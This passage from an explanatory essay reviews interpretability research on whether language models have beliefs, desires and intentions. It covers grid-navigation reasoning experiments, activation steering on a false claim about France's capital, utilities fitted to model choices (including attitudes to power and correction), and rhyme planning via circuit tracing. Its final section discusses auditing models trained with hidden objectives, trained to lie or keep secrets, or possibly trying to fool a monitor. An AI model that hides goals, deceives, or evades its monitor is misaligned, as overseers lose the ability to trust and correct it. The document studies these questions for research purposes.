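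The method also doesn't quite solve for beliefs and values together. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values using the model's true position at each decision, and used its estimated beliefs only afterwards. If the model went left because it was wrong about where it was, the fitted values would show a preference for whatever lay to the left. Fitting the values using the decoded beliefs instead would be closer to what Lewis had in mind, because the move would then be attributed to the mistaken belief.

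Direct questions provide another kind of evidence. In three decisions, the model walked into a wall but, when asked separately, correctly reported that the way was blocked. The question may have prompted it to work out something it hadn't considered when it moved, just as a person who walks into a glass door could say, if asked, that there was a door there. Three cases show that this happens but are too few to estimate how often.

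### Changes of mind

Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move, to track its preference as it developed. On average, the model changed its preferred move six times before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. When the model stated a decision in its reasoning, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

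The model's reported beliefs rarely changed when these preferences did. The researchers asked it about the four neighbouring squares, the key and the door. Across 682 changes of preferred move, an answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right only 14 times. The model switched from a good move to a bad one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases all six answers were right throughout.

A change in belief could still explain why the model changed its mind, because the six questions covered only its immediate situation. A person choosing between two roads to the station can be certain of where she is and still keep changing her mind about which road is shorter. The model may likewise have changed its belief about which route was quicker, which none of the questions covered. A probe for that belief would be a useful addition to the experiment.

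The written reasoning strongly influenced the choice. When the researchers gave the model one map with reasoning from another decision, it put 60–67% of its probability on the move that the borrowed reasoning had led to, and 13–17% on the move it had made with the original map. Adding a sentence that endorsed its second choice usually made it switch. By contrast, adding to the activations a direction associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random direction did. Replacing the activations at the last 12 tokens with those from another decision worked in at most 20.8% of cases. Other edits might work, so these failures don't show that the activations are irrelevant.

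### Paris or New York

Steering worked better in a study of factual questions, *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told models that the capital of France was New York, then asked them to name the capital. While the models reasoned before answering, the researchers measured how strongly "Paris" and "New York" were represented in the models' activations.

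To do this, they took an activation vector from the reasoning and inserted it in place of "x" in a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted the vector as encoding Paris. They repeated this for many layers and positions, then subtracted the share of vectors that encoded New York from the share that encoded Paris.

With no false claim, the median difference for Gemma 3 27B was 0.45 in favour of the true answer. A plain false assertion moved it to −0.35, in favour of the false answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, the median fell from 0.61 to 0.21, still in favour of the true answer. Both models gave more weight to a claim attributed to *Encyclopaedia Britannica* than to one from an anonymous Reddit post, as we would expect of a belief that responds to evidence.

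The difference also predicted the final answer. When the researchers strengthened the representation of the rejected answer during the reasoning, the relative scores of the two answers shifted in the intended direction in 66.7–85.4% of cases, where chance was 50%. A shift counted as a success even if the final answer stayed the same, though some answers did change.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues use "belief" to mean a representation that guides the model's response, whether or not the model holds it to be true. This makes their measure hard to use for separating beliefs from goals. Gemma's score was −0.49 when they instructed it to treat the user's claims as authoritative and −0.01 when they instructed it to trust its own knowledge. Neither instruction is evidence about France. Both specify what kind of answer to give, so the change in score may have more to do with the model's goals than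 with its beliefs.

Llama also accepted the false claim more often when it was told to trust the user than when it was told to trust its own knowledge, and the gap was wider when both answers were prominent in its activations. As this conflict between the answers went from low to high, acceptance rose from 39% to 53% when Llama was told to trust the user, and fell from 11% to 7% when it was told to trust its own knowledge. This fits the same reading, because a goal of obeying the user would matter most when the model's representations don't settle the answer.

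### Utilities fitted to choices

Another approach is to ask a model directly which of two outcomes it prefers, and to repeat this for many pairs. Researchers can then look for a set of utilities that explains the choices. A simple version assumes that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(U(B) − U(A)))

If a model chooses A over B 73% of the time, U(A) is 1 higher than U(B). If it also chooses B over C 73% of the time, U(A) must be 2 higher than U(C), so the model should choose A over C about 88% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, no single set of utilities fits its choices well.

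*Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted utilities to the preferences of language models and concluded that the models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating biases in their training data. It also examined whether the utilities have the expected utility property, under which a coin toss between outcomes worth 10 and 4 has a utility of 7. It further examined how models trade one good against another, how much they discount the future, and their attitudes to power and to being corrected.

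The main difficulty is that coherent answers may not reflect the subject's own goals. A subject forced to choose will give an answer even if it doesn't care about either outcome. A novelist could answer a thousand questions coherently as a miser would, and an interpreter would recover the miser's utilities, not the novelist's. Smith and colleagues' point about chatbots applies here too, since choosing an option in a questionnaire is another statement. If a model prefers an outcome in a questionnaire but does nothing to bring it about when it has the tools and the opportunity, its fitted utility is weak evidence of its goals.

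A model's answers also depend on its beliefs. A model that prefers a new hospital in Lagos to one in Leeds may value patients in Lagos more, or it may value all patients equally and think Lagos needs a hospital more. The numbers fitted to its choices would be the same in either case. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson made a similar complaint about theorems that start from human preferences. Researchers could reduce the problem by specifying how many lives each hospital would save, if the model accepted the figures.

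A more demanding account of desire would include other signs. Friedman and Duede discuss a list that Cappelen and Dever use, which says that a subject that desires something also tends to believe it is good and to notice information relevant to it. A subject can have a desire without showing every sign. Researchers could test for some of these signs in a language model, for instance by checking whether a model that says it values animal welfare notices a passing mention of battery cages in a document about something else.

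### Planning a rhyme

An intention is closer to action than a desire is. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams contrasts believing that there is beer in the fridge with intending to put some there. The belief is supposed to match what is in the fridge, and the intention to change it.

Poetry can test whether language models have anything similar. A model writes a couplet one token at a time, and the second line has to rhyme with the first. It could choose the rhyming word when it reaches the end of the second line, or choose it early and write towards it. Friedman and Duede describe how Jack Lindsey and colleagues investigated this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using a method called *circuit tracing*.

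To trace a circuit, researchers first build a replacement for parts of the model. They train it to produce the same outputs from the same inputs, but with far fewer units active at once. People can often recognise what these units, called *features*, respond to. Researchers then trace how the features affect one another. Some, called *output features*, directly change the probability of particular tokens. In the couplets, an output feature for a rhyming word can be active well before the word is due. Such representations can concern a token at least ten positions ahead.

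Williams compared output features with five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. He also considered *function vectors*, which represent a task that a model has picked up from examples. A model that reads "hot, cold; big, small; wet," can continue with "dry", and researchers can extract a vector from its attention heads that makes it give opposites in other contexts. Friedman and Duede summarise his conclusions about both kinds of representation:

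| Property of an intention | Williams's assessment |
|---|---|
| Its function is to make the world match its content | Plausibly present |
| It can concern something well in the future | Present over short distances |
| Many different actions could satisfy it | Present |
| It resists reconsideration and has to fit with other intentions | Doubtful |
| It has a central role in a system of plans | Doubtful |

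Williams questions whether models commit to a choice, because a model may settle on "hat" as its final word while "cat" continues to influence the line it writes. A person who had decided on "hat" would normally stop considering "cat". In his abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, Williams calls the result mixed, with many similarities to human intentions but important differences. He said in the interview that there may be no clean yes-or-no answer to whether models have intentions.

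Friedman and Duede disagree about "cat". People often keep a second option open while carrying out a plan. Someone who intends to catch the 9:15 train may walk to the station past the bus stop, in case the train is cancelled. Her interest in the bus doesn't show that she has no intention to take the train. A poet might likewise write a line that could end with either word.

If that is right, the continued influence of "cat" can't settle the matter, and a better test would be how easily the model changes its mind. Okcu and colleagues' grid experiment provides some evidence. When GPT-OSS-20B gave a move a probability of at least 0.95, adding one sentence saying that another move was correct still changed its preference in 62.5% of cases. Across all the cases they tested, a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6%. This looks like weak commitment, although they put the sentence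 into the model's own reasoning, where it would look like the model's own conclusion, and people also abandon a plan they conclude is a mistake. A fairer test would add a weak reason to switch, such as a slightly more scenic route, and see whether the model ignored it.

### Goals that researchers plant

When a model develops a goal that nobody deliberately trained into it, researchers have no known answer to check an interpretation against. They can get around this by training a model to have a particular hidden objective and asking investigators who don't know the objective to find it. Whether the investigators succeed depends partly on what they can examine.

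Investigators who have access only to conversations can question the model and watch what it does. This may be enough if the model isn't very secretive. Smith and colleagues point out that models trained to lie will often admit it when asked. Further training can make a model keep its secret, but then the people who planted the secret can't check that it is there by asking. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing secrets that affect more than what a model asserts. In one example they cite, researchers trained a model to believe that its user was of a particular gender but not to say so, and the belief still affected its behavior.

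Investigators who can also read activations have more evidence. Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles, for example, sometimes recovered a hidden word or instruction. Access to the training data would be even more useful. If researchers planted the objective by writing documents about it, an investigator could read those documents.

These tests may make the task look easier than it is. A planted goal usually comes from a short period of narrow additional training, so an investigator can compare the model before and after, as Karvonen and colleagues did with the model trained on risky financial advice. If a goal developed gradually during ordinary training, there would be no clear point before it to compare against, and no document would state it. The investigators also know there is something to find and roughly what form it will take.

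The researchers may also be wrong about what they planted. Smith and colleagues warn that ordinary fine-tuning shapes a model's actions, so a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to mislead her. If researchers instead plant a belief by training a model on documents, they need the same methods to check whether the model holds it as they would to interpret any other model. The loan model is closer to the natural case. Its trainers know exactly which summaries earned a reward, but they can't tell from that whether it is trying to fool the monitor.
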